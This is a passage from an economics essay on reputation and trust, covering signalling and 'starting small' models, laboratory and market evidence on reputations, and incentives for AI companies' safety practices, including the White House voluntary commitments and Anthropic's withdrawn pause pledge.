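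An example in the spirit of Sobel's theory shows when an enemy waits to lie. In each of two rounds, an informant knows whether the truth is 0 or 1 and reports it to a listener, who then picks a number between 0 and 1. The listener loses the square of the distance between that number and the truth. The informant is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever the listener loses. The listener thinks there is a 60% chance that the informant is a friend. The second round counts w times as much as the first.

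Suppose the listener expects the truth from everyone in the first round. An enemy that lies then gains 1 but exposes itself. In the second round the listener ignores the report and picks 1/2, which gives the enemy w/4. An enemy that tells the truth gains nothing at first. In the second round, the listener allows for a 40% chance of a lie by picking a number 0.4 away from the report, so a lie misleads the listener by 0.6 and gains the enemy 0.36w. Waiting is better if

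0.36w > 1 + 0.25w,

which means that w must be above about 9.

If the second round is ten times as important as the first, a friend and an enemy both tell the truth in the first, so the listener's estimate of the probability that the speaker is a friend stays at 60%. If the two rounds are equally important, an enemy lies in the first about 70% of the time, so a truthful report raises the estimate to 83%. The strength of a truthful first report as evidence therefore depends on the relative importance of the second round.

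### Starting small

An audience that can set the stakes can use them to learn the other player's type. Joel Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) study two partners who jointly set the stakes of their relationship, while each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. Neither knows the other's type. According to *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020), a low type prefers to betray its partner, while a high type prefers to cooperate as long as its partner does. Betrayal benefits the betrayer, injures the partner and ends the game.

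If the stakes start small and grow, two high types can cooperate permanently, however pessimistic they were about each other at first. The initial stakes can be small enough that betrayal does little damage. In the 2002 paper, where the partners commit to a schedule of stakes, the best equilibria separate the types quickly. Separation is slower in the 1999 paper, where the schedule must withstand renegotiation. A grant summary on Grantome gives arms treaties as an example. Countries usually disarm in phases, because one huge agreement would be disastrous for a country that complied while the other cheated.

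The stakes must not grow too fast, or a developer that would cheat at high stakes may behave well at low ones. Suppose a landlord orders boilers every year and stops after one bad delivery. The maker's costs are so high that it loses £100 on each good boiler, but it makes £400 on each bad one. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, it prefers cheating now to cheating next year as long as orders grow by less than about 32% a year. If the landlord orders ten boilers and plans to increase the order by 30% a year, the maker cheats on the first ten. If orders instead double every year from ten to 320 and then level off, it delivers good boilers at a loss for five years and cheats on the 320. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) similarly conclude that when two people play a prisoner's dilemma twice, the second round should have larger stakes, but not too much larger.

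Starting with small stakes exposes a partner that would not gain from a long, careful relationship. The patient normal developer described at the start of this section would gain from one, so customers could raise the temptation gradually from 1 to 18 without learning whether the developer would resist 25.

In Atakan and colleagues' model, stakes can rise for a long time without revealing the decision-maker's type. An adviser reports to a decision-maker who may secretly be biased, much as a safety engineer might advise a boiler maker that may care more about cost than it admits. A biased decision-maker behaves well for a time because the adviser stops giving useful information after one biased decision. If b is the size of the possible bias, a biased decision-maker loses b² times the current stakes by acting without bias, and a quarter of the next period's stakes by losing the adviser's information.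 To balance these losses, each period's stakes are 4b² times the previous period's, so they rise if b is above 1/2 and fall if it is below.

In one of the paper's cases, b is 1, the relationship lasts ten periods, and the adviser initially thinks there is a 90% chance that the decision-maker is biased. The stakes quadruple each period. For the first six periods, which contain 0.4% of the total stakes, a biased decision-maker always acts as an unbiased one would, so the adviser's estimate of the probability that it is unbiased stays at 10%. That estimate then rises to 50% by the last period, which contains three quarters of the total stakes.

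Small trials are more useful for judging ability than for judging intentions. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, study buyers who place a trial order to learn whether a supplier in a less developed country can carry out a large project. A supplier that cannot weld will probably weld badly on a small order too, but one that intends to cheat on the large order has good reason to do the small one well.

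### When nobody controls the stakes

Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022), in *Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes*, let the stakes vary at random. In each period, everyone sees current conditions, and a firm either continues a good practice or abandons it permanently. A strong type always continues, while a weak type gains more from continuing when conditions are good and when its reputation is high. In one example, an oil company's green projects are harder to justify when oil prices are low.

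In good conditions a weak company always continues, so investors learn nothing when it does. In bad enough conditions it may give up, so continuing is evidence of strength. In between, it randomises, and if it continues, its reputation rises just enough to make continuing worthwhile. The game has essentially one equilibrium, in which a company's reputation depends only on investors' initial belief and the worst conditions in which it has continued.

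The table uses one of Gryglewicz and Kolb's sets of payoffs, in which conditions average 1, and an initial belief of 10%.

| Worst conditions so far | Share of years at least as bad | Probability of the strong type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 70% |

If conditions never fall below 0.51 for forty years, the company's reputation stays where it started, but one year at 0.2 raises it to 61%. With these payoffs, the probability investors assign to the company being strong never exceeds 75%, because a weak company with that reputation would continue in any conditions.

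Once a weak company has got through a hard year at 0.3, its better reputation also makes it certain to continue whenever conditions are no worse than that. Investors can then count on the practice in milder years, even though they are still unsure of the company's type. Gryglewicz and Kolb note that such a company may look as if it is continuing only because it has already spent so much.

Hard conditions are a more severe test when they tend to last. If there is an even chance that next year's conditions repeat this year's, continuing at 0.4 raises the probability of the strong type to 47% instead of 32%. An old test may also lose its value if the company's type can change unseen. Gryglewicz and Kolb point out that a high reputation then drifts down between tests and is no longer determined by the worst past conditions.

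Gryglewicz and Kolb consider their account consistent with events in Canada in 2020, when several oil companies reduced their environmental spending while oil demand and prices were low. After an announcement of nearly C$2 billion in cuts, a large investment fund that had already sold its holdings said the cuts showed it had been right to sell.

Another version of the model is closer to the boiler maker's situation. An online seller receives orders of varying value and can take the payment without delivering, so it gains more by cheating on more valuable orders. In this version, the seller's reputation depends on the most valuable order it has ever delivered, and an opportunist cheats only on an order worth more than that. A clean record is therefore grounds for trusting the seller with orders up to that value, and delivering more small orders gives no further reason for trust.

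This requires the audience to see how large each temptation was. In Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), *A reputation for honesty*, only the long-lived player sees how its payoffs have changed, and it announces what it intends to do before anyone acts. It builds a reputation for keeping its word rather than for following a fixed rule of always taking care. A boiler maker with that reputation could warn customers which years it would skip an inspection, and they could hold off buying in those years.

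### When a failure would end the firm

The limit of 19 applies only if the firm expects to stay in business. If a boiler maker has an even chance of closing within the year anyway, its effective δ falls from 0.95 to 0.475, and losing its reputation costs it only about 0.9. That is less than the ordinary saving of 1 from carelessness, so the firm will be careless. Customers who have seen decades of care may not know that the firm is at risk of closing.

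The threat can also fail at a healthy firm if customers notice only a disaster that would close it. A trusted developer that earns 2 a year has future earnings worth 38 today, and it cannot lose more than that, however many people the disaster harms. Suppose carelessness saves it 1 and adds one percentage point to the chance of such a disaster this year. The added expected loss is only 0.38, so the developer is careless. It would take care only if carelessness added more than about 2.6 points. Customers can't increase the loss by threatening to leave, because the disaster would already have closed the firm, and a closed firm may be unable to pay a fine. An inspector who reveals carelessness before a disaster restores the threat, since the developer then loses 19 for certain.

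### Rare disasters

A clean record also has a statistical limit, whatever the developer's motives. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who had started to report series of operations without a single death or complication. They recommend the statistician Hanley's rule that if an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

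The rule follows from the chance of n clean trials in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if each trial independently fails with probability p. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. If the failure rate were 1%, 300 trials would all be clean only about 5% of the time. So 300 clean trials are good evidence against failure rates above 1%, but they are compatible with a rate of one in 200. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

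Trials that share a cause of failure provide less evidence than independent ones. Running 3,000 boilers of one design through a mild winter may hardly test for a flaw that appears only in severe cold.

Rare failures also make it hard to tell careful developers from careless ones. Suppose a careful developer has a disaster once in 10,000 years on average and a careless one once in 1,000. The careless developer has a 95% chance of avoiding a disaster for fifty years. Fifty years without a disaster therefore raise the probability of the always-careful type only from 2% to 2.1%, even if every normal developer was careless the whole time.

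Customers could solve this problem by observing enough independent trials under the same conditions, or by observing the developer's care directly instead of waiting for disasters. Neither would help with the patient developer that is careful at low stakes. Its true failure rate in ordinary years may be close to zero, and customers could measure that rate perfectly without learning what the developer would do for a gain of 25.

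### When a low-stakes record carries over

A safe record at low stakes is informative if some developers that would fail at high stakes would also have failed at low stakes. Suppose customers think there is a 2% chance that the developer is always careful, a 49% chance that it is a patient normal type, and a 49% chance that it is a normal type too impatient to resist even a saving of 1. One careful year rules out the impatient type. Customers are then 96% sure that the developer is the patient normal type, so they have good reason to expect care in any year when the saving is below 19. But the chance they give to it refusing a saving of 25 rises only from 2% to 4%.

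Refusing past temptations is stronger evidence that a developer will refuse a future one when they are closer to it in size. Suppose each developer has a fixed limit, the largest saving it would refuse, and customers think every limit between 0 and 40 is equally likely. The chance that a developer would refuse 25 is then 37.5%. If it has already refused 10, the chance rises to 50%, and if it has refused 20, to 75%. Refusing 10 fifty times instead of once leaves the chance at 50%. Even a developer that has refused 25 may have a limit of 30 if real firms, like every type in Pei's model, gain something from betrayal.

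Care that costs more than a reputation is worth is the most direct evidence of an always-careful type. In the simplest model, a developer that refuses a saving of 25 at δ = 0.95 cannot be normal, but customers can seldom be so sure. Suppose a boiler maker carries out a recall that appears to cost it 25, but customers see a 10% chance that a normal maker would have done the same, perhaps because a court was about to order the recall. The probability they assign to the always-careful type then rises from 2% to 17%. A second such recall would raise it to 67%, but only if the maker's possible selfish reasons for the two recalls were independent. If the same pending lawsuit could explain both, the second recall adds little evidence.

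## Evidence from laboratory games and markets

The worked examples assumed a 2% chance that the developer is always careful. In a laboratory, researchers can set such a probability by paying some participants to prefer honesty and telling the others how many such participants there are. Camerer and Weigelt (1988) did this in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, using a lending game that several later experiments have adapted.

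### A lending game with a known share of honest borrowers

In one lending game, a borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender sees what the borrower did with any earlier loans and then lends or refuses, and a borrower that gets a loan either repays it or defaults. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for one version. A lender gets 40 if the borrower repays, −100 if it defaults and 10 from refusing. An ordinary borrower gets 60 from repaying, 150 from defaulting and 10 without a loan. The remaining 33% of borrowers are honest, meaning that their payoffs make repaying their best choice. Lenders know this percentage but not which borrowers are honest.

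With these payoffs, a lender should lend only if repayment is at least 79% likely. Working backwards from the eighth period, as in the product-choice game with a known end, gives the chance that an ordinary borrower with a clean record repays.

| Period | If lenders believe the stated 33% | If lenders also think 17% of the other borrowers are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% |
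| 5 | 65% | 85% |
| 6 | 58% | 58% |
| 7 | 44% | 44% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% |

Actual play roughly followed this pattern. Defaults became more common towards the end of the game, but borrowers repaid more often and for longer than predicted in the first column of percentages. Lenders also occasionally lent to a borrower that had already defaulted, which in theory should never happen.

Camerer and Weigelt found that the extra repayment made sense if lenders thought 17% of the borrowers with ordinary payoffs would prefer to repay anyway. They called this belief "homemade" because participants brought it with them. The estimate was close to 17% in sessions with 33% honest borrowers and in sessions with 10%. They then ran sessions in which no borrower had honest payoffs. Lenders who believed that every borrower cared only about money should have made no loans, but a homemade belief of about 17% again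 gave the best fit.

The last result supports the type-based approach. An equilibrium reputation would have unravelled from the known last period, and the experimenters had not created any honest types. A belief of this size is much larger than the 2% in the worked example. If people really start with it, a normal developer in the product-choice game would be certain to take care as long as four or more periods remained, instead of seven or more.

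The 17% estimate rests on little data, however. Schmidt points out that Camerer and Weigelt calculated it from the first period in which many borrowers defaulted, and so ignored most of what the participants did. Schmidt's own analysis uses every move and estimates the share that must be random under each theory. In the last third of the sessions without honest borrowers, that share is 100% for the theory without a homemade belief and 19% for the theory with one. The 19% is down from 48% in the first third, so participants probably needed time to learn the game. But Schmidt found that the size of the corrections needed was not consistent across experimental designs.

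John Neral and Jack Ochs tested the theory in another way in 1992, by lowering an ordinary borrower's payoff from defaulting. The theory oddly predicts that once borrowers start to randomise, lenders should lend less often when borrowers are less tempted to default. This is because lenders must lend just often enough to keep borrowers undecided between repaying and defaulting. When defaulting pays 150, it gains a borrower 90 now, and a loan next period is worth 140 more than a refusal, so lenders should lend with probability 90/140, or 64%. If defaulting paid only 100, those amounts would fall to 40 and 90, and the probability would fall to 44%. Borrowers should repay at the same rate in both cases, because that rate depends only on the lenders' payoffs.

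Both predictions failed, and assuming a homemade belief cannot explain the failure. *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Cox, Jones and colleagues, 2015) reports that players responded in the opposite direction. I think this is the most damaging laboratory result for the exact theory, though not for the general idea that people protect their record while it is useful.

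Neral and Ochs also had each borrower face a single lender for six periods, instead of a new lender each time. *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* reports that in chain-store and buyer-seller games, players who would meet the same opponent again challenged its reputation significantly more often than players who met it once, although the theory predicts no difference. Opponents were more predictable than the theory requires, so a challenge revealed something about later rounds that only a player who would still be there could use. A regulator may therefore test a developer's record more often than individual customers would.

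### Experiments that separate the two approaches

Cox and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens had pairs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The game was likely to end too soon for selfish players to sustain cooperation, so a reputation maintained in equilibrium among selfish players could not explain any cooperation that occurred. Participants could make their choice depend on whether the current round was the last. Between a third and two thirds of the second movers who cooperated did so only when the game would continue. They were protecting a reputation, presumably because they thought the other player might take them for someone who cooperates willingly. The rest cooperated even in the last round, which shows that some players were willing cooperators.

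Other evidence supports equilibrium reputations. Pedro Dal Bó found more cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas with an uncertain end than in ones with a known end and the same expected length. Participants could doubt each other's type in both versions, so the difference probably comes from the chance, in every round, that another will follow. In later work, he and Guillaume Fréchette found that people sustain cooperation only when it is an equilibrium, but that this isn't enough to guarantee it. That fits a theory with both good and bad equilibria. However, Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace found no significant difference in cooperation between games of known, random and ambiguous length.

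#### Revealing people's past play

Cox and colleagues tried to remove the uncertainty about players' types. Their 264 participants played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first and the other responded. Each participant played five games against different opponents, then five more against new ones. In half the sessions, both players could see how the other had behaved in the first five games before they started the second five. In the rest, only the second mover could. During the first five games, participants had been told only that there would be a second experiment, not that anyone would see their choices, so they had no reason to try to impress later opponents.

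Someone who had regularly cooperated for eight rounds and then defected could no longer pass for a committed cooperator. In the theory of Kreps and colleagues, first movers should stop trusting such a person, and cooperation should unravel. But cooperation did not collapse when first movers could see the second mover's history. First movers cooperated 61% of the time when they could see it and 53% when they couldn't. Second movers were willing to return cooperation 73% of the time when their history was visible, compared with 68% when it was hidden. These increases are only weakly significant.

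Individual behaviour is even harder to reconcile with the theory. Of the 38 second movers whose histories showed them to be selfish, only 10 mainly defected in the later games, and 21 became more cooperative than before. Among first movers who had usually started by defecting, 19 of the 26 who could see histories began to trust, compared with 10 of the 31 who could not.

Cox and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, in which each player guesses how long the other will keep cooperating and plans to defect shortly before then, without considering what the other player expects. Even a person who believes that the opponent is equally likely to defect in any round will cooperate until nearly the end. Under this explanation, a selfish person's history can increase trust because it shows that the person cooperates for most of the game. John Kagel and Peter McGee found something similar when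 they let teams of two discuss their moves. The teams tried to defect one round before their opponents, and their conversations contained no sign of a plan to imitate a more cooperative type.

An earlier paper, *Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996), compared reputation building with altruism as explanations for cooperation in one-shot and repeated games. By Cox and colleagues' account, only a quarter of the participants behaved as reputation building predicts, even though average cooperation fell over time much as the theory predicts. Averages can therefore make the theory look more accurate than it is. These games all have a known end, which is where the theory requires people to reason furthest ahead, so the results are weaker evidence about a developer with no closing date.

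#### What customers infer from a bad product

Noe, Rebello and Rietz (2026), in *Governance, Reputation, Crises and Recovery*, ran a game much closer to product choice. Students at the University of Iowa played as firms and customers in 12 sessions, each with 24 rounds of two periods. A good product was worth 1,000 francs, the experiment's currency, and a bad one nothing. A committed firm always used a method that never failed. An ordinary firm could instead use a method that saved 60 francs but produced a bad product 95% of the time. Customers saw the quality of the first product before they named the most they would pay for the second.

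In the second period, every ordinary firm had to use the cheaper method, and customers knew it. Because the first product could not affect how an ordinary firm would behave next, customers' only reason to pay less after a bad one was what it revealed about the firm's type. The second price therefore isolates type-based reputation unusually well.

The table covers the second half of the sessions in which a firm had no chance to reform. The calculated values come from applying Bayes' rule to the observed rate at which ordinary firms used the safe method in the first period. That rate was 68% when a quarter of firms were committed and 75% when an eighth were.

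| Share of committed firms | Price after a good product | Calculated value | Price after a bad product | Calculated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 412 | 357 | 107 | 50 |
| 12.5% | 310 | 199 | 98 | 50 |

Customers paid too much in every case, but they drew the right kind of inference from product quality. When a quarter of firms were committed, customers paid 305 francs less after a bad product than after a good one, almost exactly the 307 that Bayes' rule implies. Ordinary firms responded to this incentive, but they did not always use the safe method in the first period, as the theory predicts they would.

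In other sessions, a firm that produced a bad product went through a reform that had a 10% chance of making it permanently safe. At those odds, which customers knew, the next product was worth 145 francs, but they paid between 268 and 286. The prospect of reform also made firms less careful beforehand. When an eighth of firms were committed and the owner ran the firm, use of the safe method fell from 75% to 49%. Noe and colleagues found no such decline when a hired manager ran the firm and would lose the job after a bad product.

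The stakes were small and each round lasted only two periods, so the experiment cannot show how long a real firm's reputation would last. The fixed second period also rules out equilibrium reputation, so the experiment does not test it.

#### Can a good name do harm in practice?

In the car mechanic's market, a good expert avoided the right repair because it would look bad. *Is Reputation Good or Bad?* (Grosskopf and Sarin, 2010) tested whether reputation can cause such harm by varying whether short-lived players could see a long-lived player's past choices, in a game where being seen could help or harm the long-lived player. Reputation was seldom harmful, and its benefits were weaker than the theory predicts.

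When players had to choose between protecting their reputation and helping the other player, they usually helped the other player. In the earlier example, most mechanics would replace the engine if the car needed it. This is reassuring about individuals dealing with one another. It is less clear that the result applies to a firm, where the person who decides whether to issue a warning may never meet the customers it would protect.

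### What an established name is worth

Sellers on eBay have public ratings from earlier buyers, but the effect of these ratings on prices is hard to isolate because sellers with better ratings may also sell better goods or describe them better. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem with a field experiment. An established dealer in vintage postcards sold matched pairs of lots, one under his usual name and the other under a new name. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for lots sold under the established name.

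In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, an earlier version of the paper, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2003) put the difference at 7.6% and judged it reasonable given the risks buyers took. They also compared new seller names with and without bad ratings. One or two bad ratings had no effect on price, even though these sellers had few good ratings to offset them.

The seller and the goods were the same, so the experiment shows that buyers value a record, but not why they do. Buyers may have thought that a seller with a long record was more likely to be honest, or that any seller with such a record had more to lose by cheating. The experiment also doesn't show that the premium keeps sellers honest. A dealer who kept one buyer's money and had to start again under a new name would need to sell about a dozen more lots at the lower price before the loss exceeded the gain, so the premium would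 deter a busy dealer but not one about to retire.

In a 2010 study, Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu followed eBay sellers over time. They found that a seller's weekly sales were growing by about 5% before the first bad rating and shrinking by about 8% after it. Later bad ratings arrived about 25% faster than the first and hurt sales much less. Sellers with worse records were more likely to leave the site, and those about to leave received more bad ratings than their lifetime average.

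The pattern fits type-based reputation fairly well. The first lapse reveals the most about a seller, and a seller whose reputation has already suffered has less reason to take care. The bad ratings before an exit look like the carelessness the models predict near the end. Equilibrium reputation can also explain much of the pattern, if buyers punish a seller after a first lapse and both sides then settle into a worse equilibrium. And because Cabral and Hortaçsu did not control who received bad ratings, some sellers may already have been running into trouble that would have reduced their sales anyway.

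The lack of any effect in the postcard experiment does not contradict the large effect here. The new sellers had little reputation to lose, and one study measured prices while the other measured sales.

### Accidents and recalls

Accidents are closer to the boiler maker's problem than late postcards are, but researchers can't assign them at random, so most look at share prices instead. They estimate how much a firm's shares would have moved with the market when the news broke, and attribute the rest of the change to the news. They then subtract fines, compensation and repairs, and call the remainder the reputational loss. If a company worth £10 billion loses 2% of its value because of the news and expects to pay £120 million in such costs, its reputational loss is £80 million. The remainder also includes anything they failed to count, such as the cost of taking more care in future.

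Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman studied serious accidents at US airlines from 1960 to 1985. After an accident, the airline's shares lost about 1% of their value on average, which was far less than the accident cost society. Passengers barely reacted before the deregulation of US air travel in 1978, and the evidence that they reacted afterwards is weak.

In a 1989 study, Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney separated airline crashes by cause. Airlines' share prices fell significantly after crashes that were the airline's fault, but not after other crashes. Part of the fall reflected higher insurance premiums, so it is not a pure measure of what passengers thought.

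A fall in an airline's sales or share price after a crash it could have prevented, with no fall after one it could not, fits both approaches to reputation. If people learn about the airline's type, they have no reason to react to a crash caused by a bird strike, which reveals nothing about how the airline treats safety. Under an equilibrium reputation, passengers would also punish only preventable crashes, because punishing the others would give the airline no extra reason to take care.

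The timing of customers' return would be more informative. Customers who are punishing a firm for a fixed period should return when it ends, even if they have learned nothing new. Those who have changed their minds about the firm should wait for new evidence, such as a change of managers or a run of good results. In practice the two motives are hard to distinguish, because firms in trouble usually reform at once. Noe and colleagues give the example of Mattel, which recalled toys with lead paint in 2007, changed suppliers and put its own staff in their factories. In 2024 it ranked 25th in a survey of the reputations of 100 prominent brands in the United States. Takata, which had manipulated test data on its airbags, filed for bankruptcy in 2017. Mattel's recovery could reflect forgiveness or a justified belief that it had changed.

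Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found in 1985 that drug and car recalls cost shareholders far more than the direct expense, and that competitors lost value as well. If customers had only punished the recalling firm or thought worse of it, its competitors should have gained. Customers may have concluded instead that the whole type of product was more dangerous than they had thought, or investors may have expected stricter regulation. The size of the penalty is also in dispute, because George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls three years later and found little sign of significant losses.

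### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

In the product-choice game, a developer's carelessness harms the same people who decide how much to rely on the developer. Suppose instead that a boiler maker saves money by dumping solvent in a river. Its boilers are as good as ever, so a customer who cares only about the boiler has no reason to stop buying.

Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly looked for reputational losses in a 2005 study of environmental violations by listed US companies between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell significantly when the violations became public, and companies that faced larger legal penalties lost more. But the losses were about as large as the fines, damages and clean-up costs, which left almost no loss to attribute to reputation. In Karpoff and Lott's 1993 study of corporate fraud, by contrast, court-imposed costs explained only a small part of the fall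 in share prices.

These two studies cover different offences and laws, which could explain some of the contrast. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo made a closer comparison in 2017, using penalties that British financial regulators imposed. The regulators kept their investigations confidential until they announced a penalty, so the news reached investors all at once. Reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fine, but firms suffered them only for misconduct that harmed customers or investors, not third parties.

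Equilibrium reputation predicts this, because customers have no stake in punishing a lapse that doesn't affect them. A simple type-based account has more trouble explaining it. If firms were either careful or careless in everything they did, customers would take a polluted river as a sign that the firm's boilers might be unsafe, and they would react. Investors seem to have expected little reaction of this kind. Perhaps they regarded care for customers and care for outsiders as separate traits, which is sensible if most firms are normal types that take care only where it is profitable. Share prices also measure expected profit, not public trust, so neighbours or officials may have thought much worse of these firms without the data showing it.

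The fine needed to make a developer take care depends on whether the victims are its customers. Suppose carelessness saves the developer 1 and there is a one in five chance that anyone finds out. If the victims are customers who would permanently stop relying fully on the developer, it loses 19 from discovery at δ = 0.95. The expected loss is 3.8, which exceeds the saving, so the developer takes care without any fine. If the victims are outsiders and customers don't react, the developer takes care only if the fine is at least 5.

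## AI developers' safety records

For an AI company, taking care slows down its work or loses it sales. It might test a model for longer before release, guard it better against theft, or refuse some customers' requests. Inept types are a bigger worry than with boilers, because a company may sincerely want to build a safe system and not know how. Observers then have to judge its ability as well as its motives from its record.

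The audience is also mixed, including chatbot users, businesses that build products on a model, investors, job applicants and governments. Users see the model's answers, but only insiders see how well the company guards the model or what it does with its computers. Some of the people at risk are not customers.

The main temptation is to get ahead of rivals. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An AI company could lose its lead through a delay that a boiler maker would hardly notice. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

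### Models of developers and users

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a user who deals with the same AI developer over several rounds. The developer can offer a safe system at extra cost, or offer an unsafe one and face a penalty when someone uses it. The user can check the developer's conduct, at a cost, and the model treats trust as checking less often. The main numerical example has ten rounds. Each use is worth 4 to the developer, and safety costs it 0.5. The user gets 4 from a safe system and −0.8 from an unsafe one.

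Suppose the penalty is only 0.1. If the user checks every round and stops using an unsafe system, the developer averages 3.5 per round from a safe system and 0.39 from an unsafe one, because the user tries the unsafe system only once. But a user who is sure that the system is safe does better by not checking, and if users never check, the developer earns 3.9 from an unsafe system and 3.5 from a safe one. Users were confident because checking gave the developer a reason to be safe, and that reason disappears when their confidence leads them to stop checking.

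In Bashir and colleagues' model, users and developers copy whichever strategies are doing well. An outcome where developers offer safe systems and everyone uses them without checking is stable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. Two other simple outcomes can be stable. In one, developers offer unsafe systems and nobody uses them. In the other, everybody uses unsafe systems, which is stable only if the penalty is low and the systems are worth having even when unsafe.

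Low checking costs help even when the penalty is too small. In simulations with a penalty of 0.1, developers quickly became safe when checks cost very little, swung between safe and unsafe when a check cost 0.5, and mostly became unsafe when it cost 1. Users can also reduce their total checking cost by checking less often once a developer has been safe for several rounds. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, a user who checks until three rounds in a row have been safe, and then checks a quarter of the time, spends less than half as much on checks as a user who always checks. When users and developers learned by trial and error instead of copying others, safe development survived at higher checking costs.

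In this model, the link between a developer's past and future behavior comes from the equilibrium. All developers have the same payoffs, and users respond to what they have seen without forming beliefs about hidden motives. Each developer picks one policy for all ten rounds, so by assumption a single observation reveals what it will do in the rest. The model therefore leaves out the most worrying kind of developer, one that behaves well until users stop checking.

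Few people can check an AI system themselves, so in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues model a press that checks for them. A user can adopt every product, adopt none, follow free reports that are no more accurate than a coin toss, or pay for reports that are right with probability q. In the main example, each user is worth 0.4 to a developer, and safety costs the developer 0.1.

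If all users follow the good reports, and these are right with probability q, a safe developer gets a share q of users and an unsafe one gets 1 − q. When safety costs 0.1, it is profitable if 0.4(2q − 1) > 0.1, so the reports must be right more than 62.5% of the time. If they are right 90% of the time, safety is profitable as long as it costs less than 0.32. In the simulations, the limit was closer to 0.25, presumably because some users always ignored the good reports.

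Good reporting also reduces its own demand, because users stop paying for reports and adopt everything once most developers are safe. Unsafe developers then exploit these users, which makes the reports valuable again. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, but it can also fail to start. In one case, cycles followed when 50% of developers were safe at the start, but when only 45% were, every developer ended up unsafe and no user adopted anything. Of nearly 1.2 million starting points, 38.6% ended that way.

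This model has no hidden type either. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues use "reputation" to mean a noisy report on the developer's current product, so the developer's past conduct does not affect the user's choice. The model also covers only harm to users, and market evidence suggests that customers respond much less to harm to outsiders than to harm to themselves.

Many people use AI models through other companies' products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a provider that sells access to its model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, adds its own safety training, and finally competes for customers. Accidents cost the firms money and damage their reputations, but they don't directly harm the provider.

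The provider still has a reason to invest, because a safer model earns higher fees, but it keeps only part of the gain. Suppose the fee includes a fixed sum, the provider has half the bargaining power, and the value of its safety data to the firms grows with the square root of the amount of data. As long as the firms also do some safety training, the provider collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. By contrast, competition generally leads the firms to invest more than would maximise that profit.

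Tsoy's model treats reputation as part of the cost of an accident. It has no types and no later periods, so it assumes the customer reaction that theories of reputation try to explain. Tsoy also considers only minor errors, leaving out catastrophic risks, for which reputational costs are least likely to be enough.

Two other models do have hidden types, but the types belong to an AI agent and a state rather than a company. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a user is unsure how honest and how able an AI agent is, and learns about its performance only by giving it work. Evidence can raise the user's opinion of one quality while lowering their opinion of the other. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), one state privately knows whether it would use a decisive advantage from AI against another, and can signal restraint before it has that advantage. A model of an AI company might need both features,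 because the public may doubt the company's competence as well as what it would do after winning the race.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody had the job of monitoring them. The companies gave up little by making them, much as a firm gives up little by promising care in the product-choice game.

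*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies that made the commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and use. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

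A zero means that the search found no adequate public document, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company might reasonably keep its security measures secret. If half of all companies protect their weights well, and 40% of those companies and 5% of the others publish enough to score a point, then a zero lowers the chance that a company protects its weights well from 50% to about 39%, while a point raises it to about 89%. Under these assumptions, the 11 zeros are much weaker evidence of poor security than they appear to be.

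The scores also have the opposite problem, because companies control what they publish. Wang and colleagues used no leaks, news reports or outside analysis, partly to keep the comparison fair. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. They may be more careful than the other companies or have larger teams writing about safety.

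It is also unclear how much the promises changed companies' behavior. A company that already tested its models for its own reasons could sign, carry on as before and score well. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to show what they did differently. They also recommend more exact wording. In one commitment, companies promise "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams, and it is hard to say what would break that promise. The evidence is also now almost two years old, and a company's managers and priorities can change in that time without outsiders noticing.

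### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic once made a more exact promise. Its safety policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor, a board member said the new policy was more flexible than binding the company in advance. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

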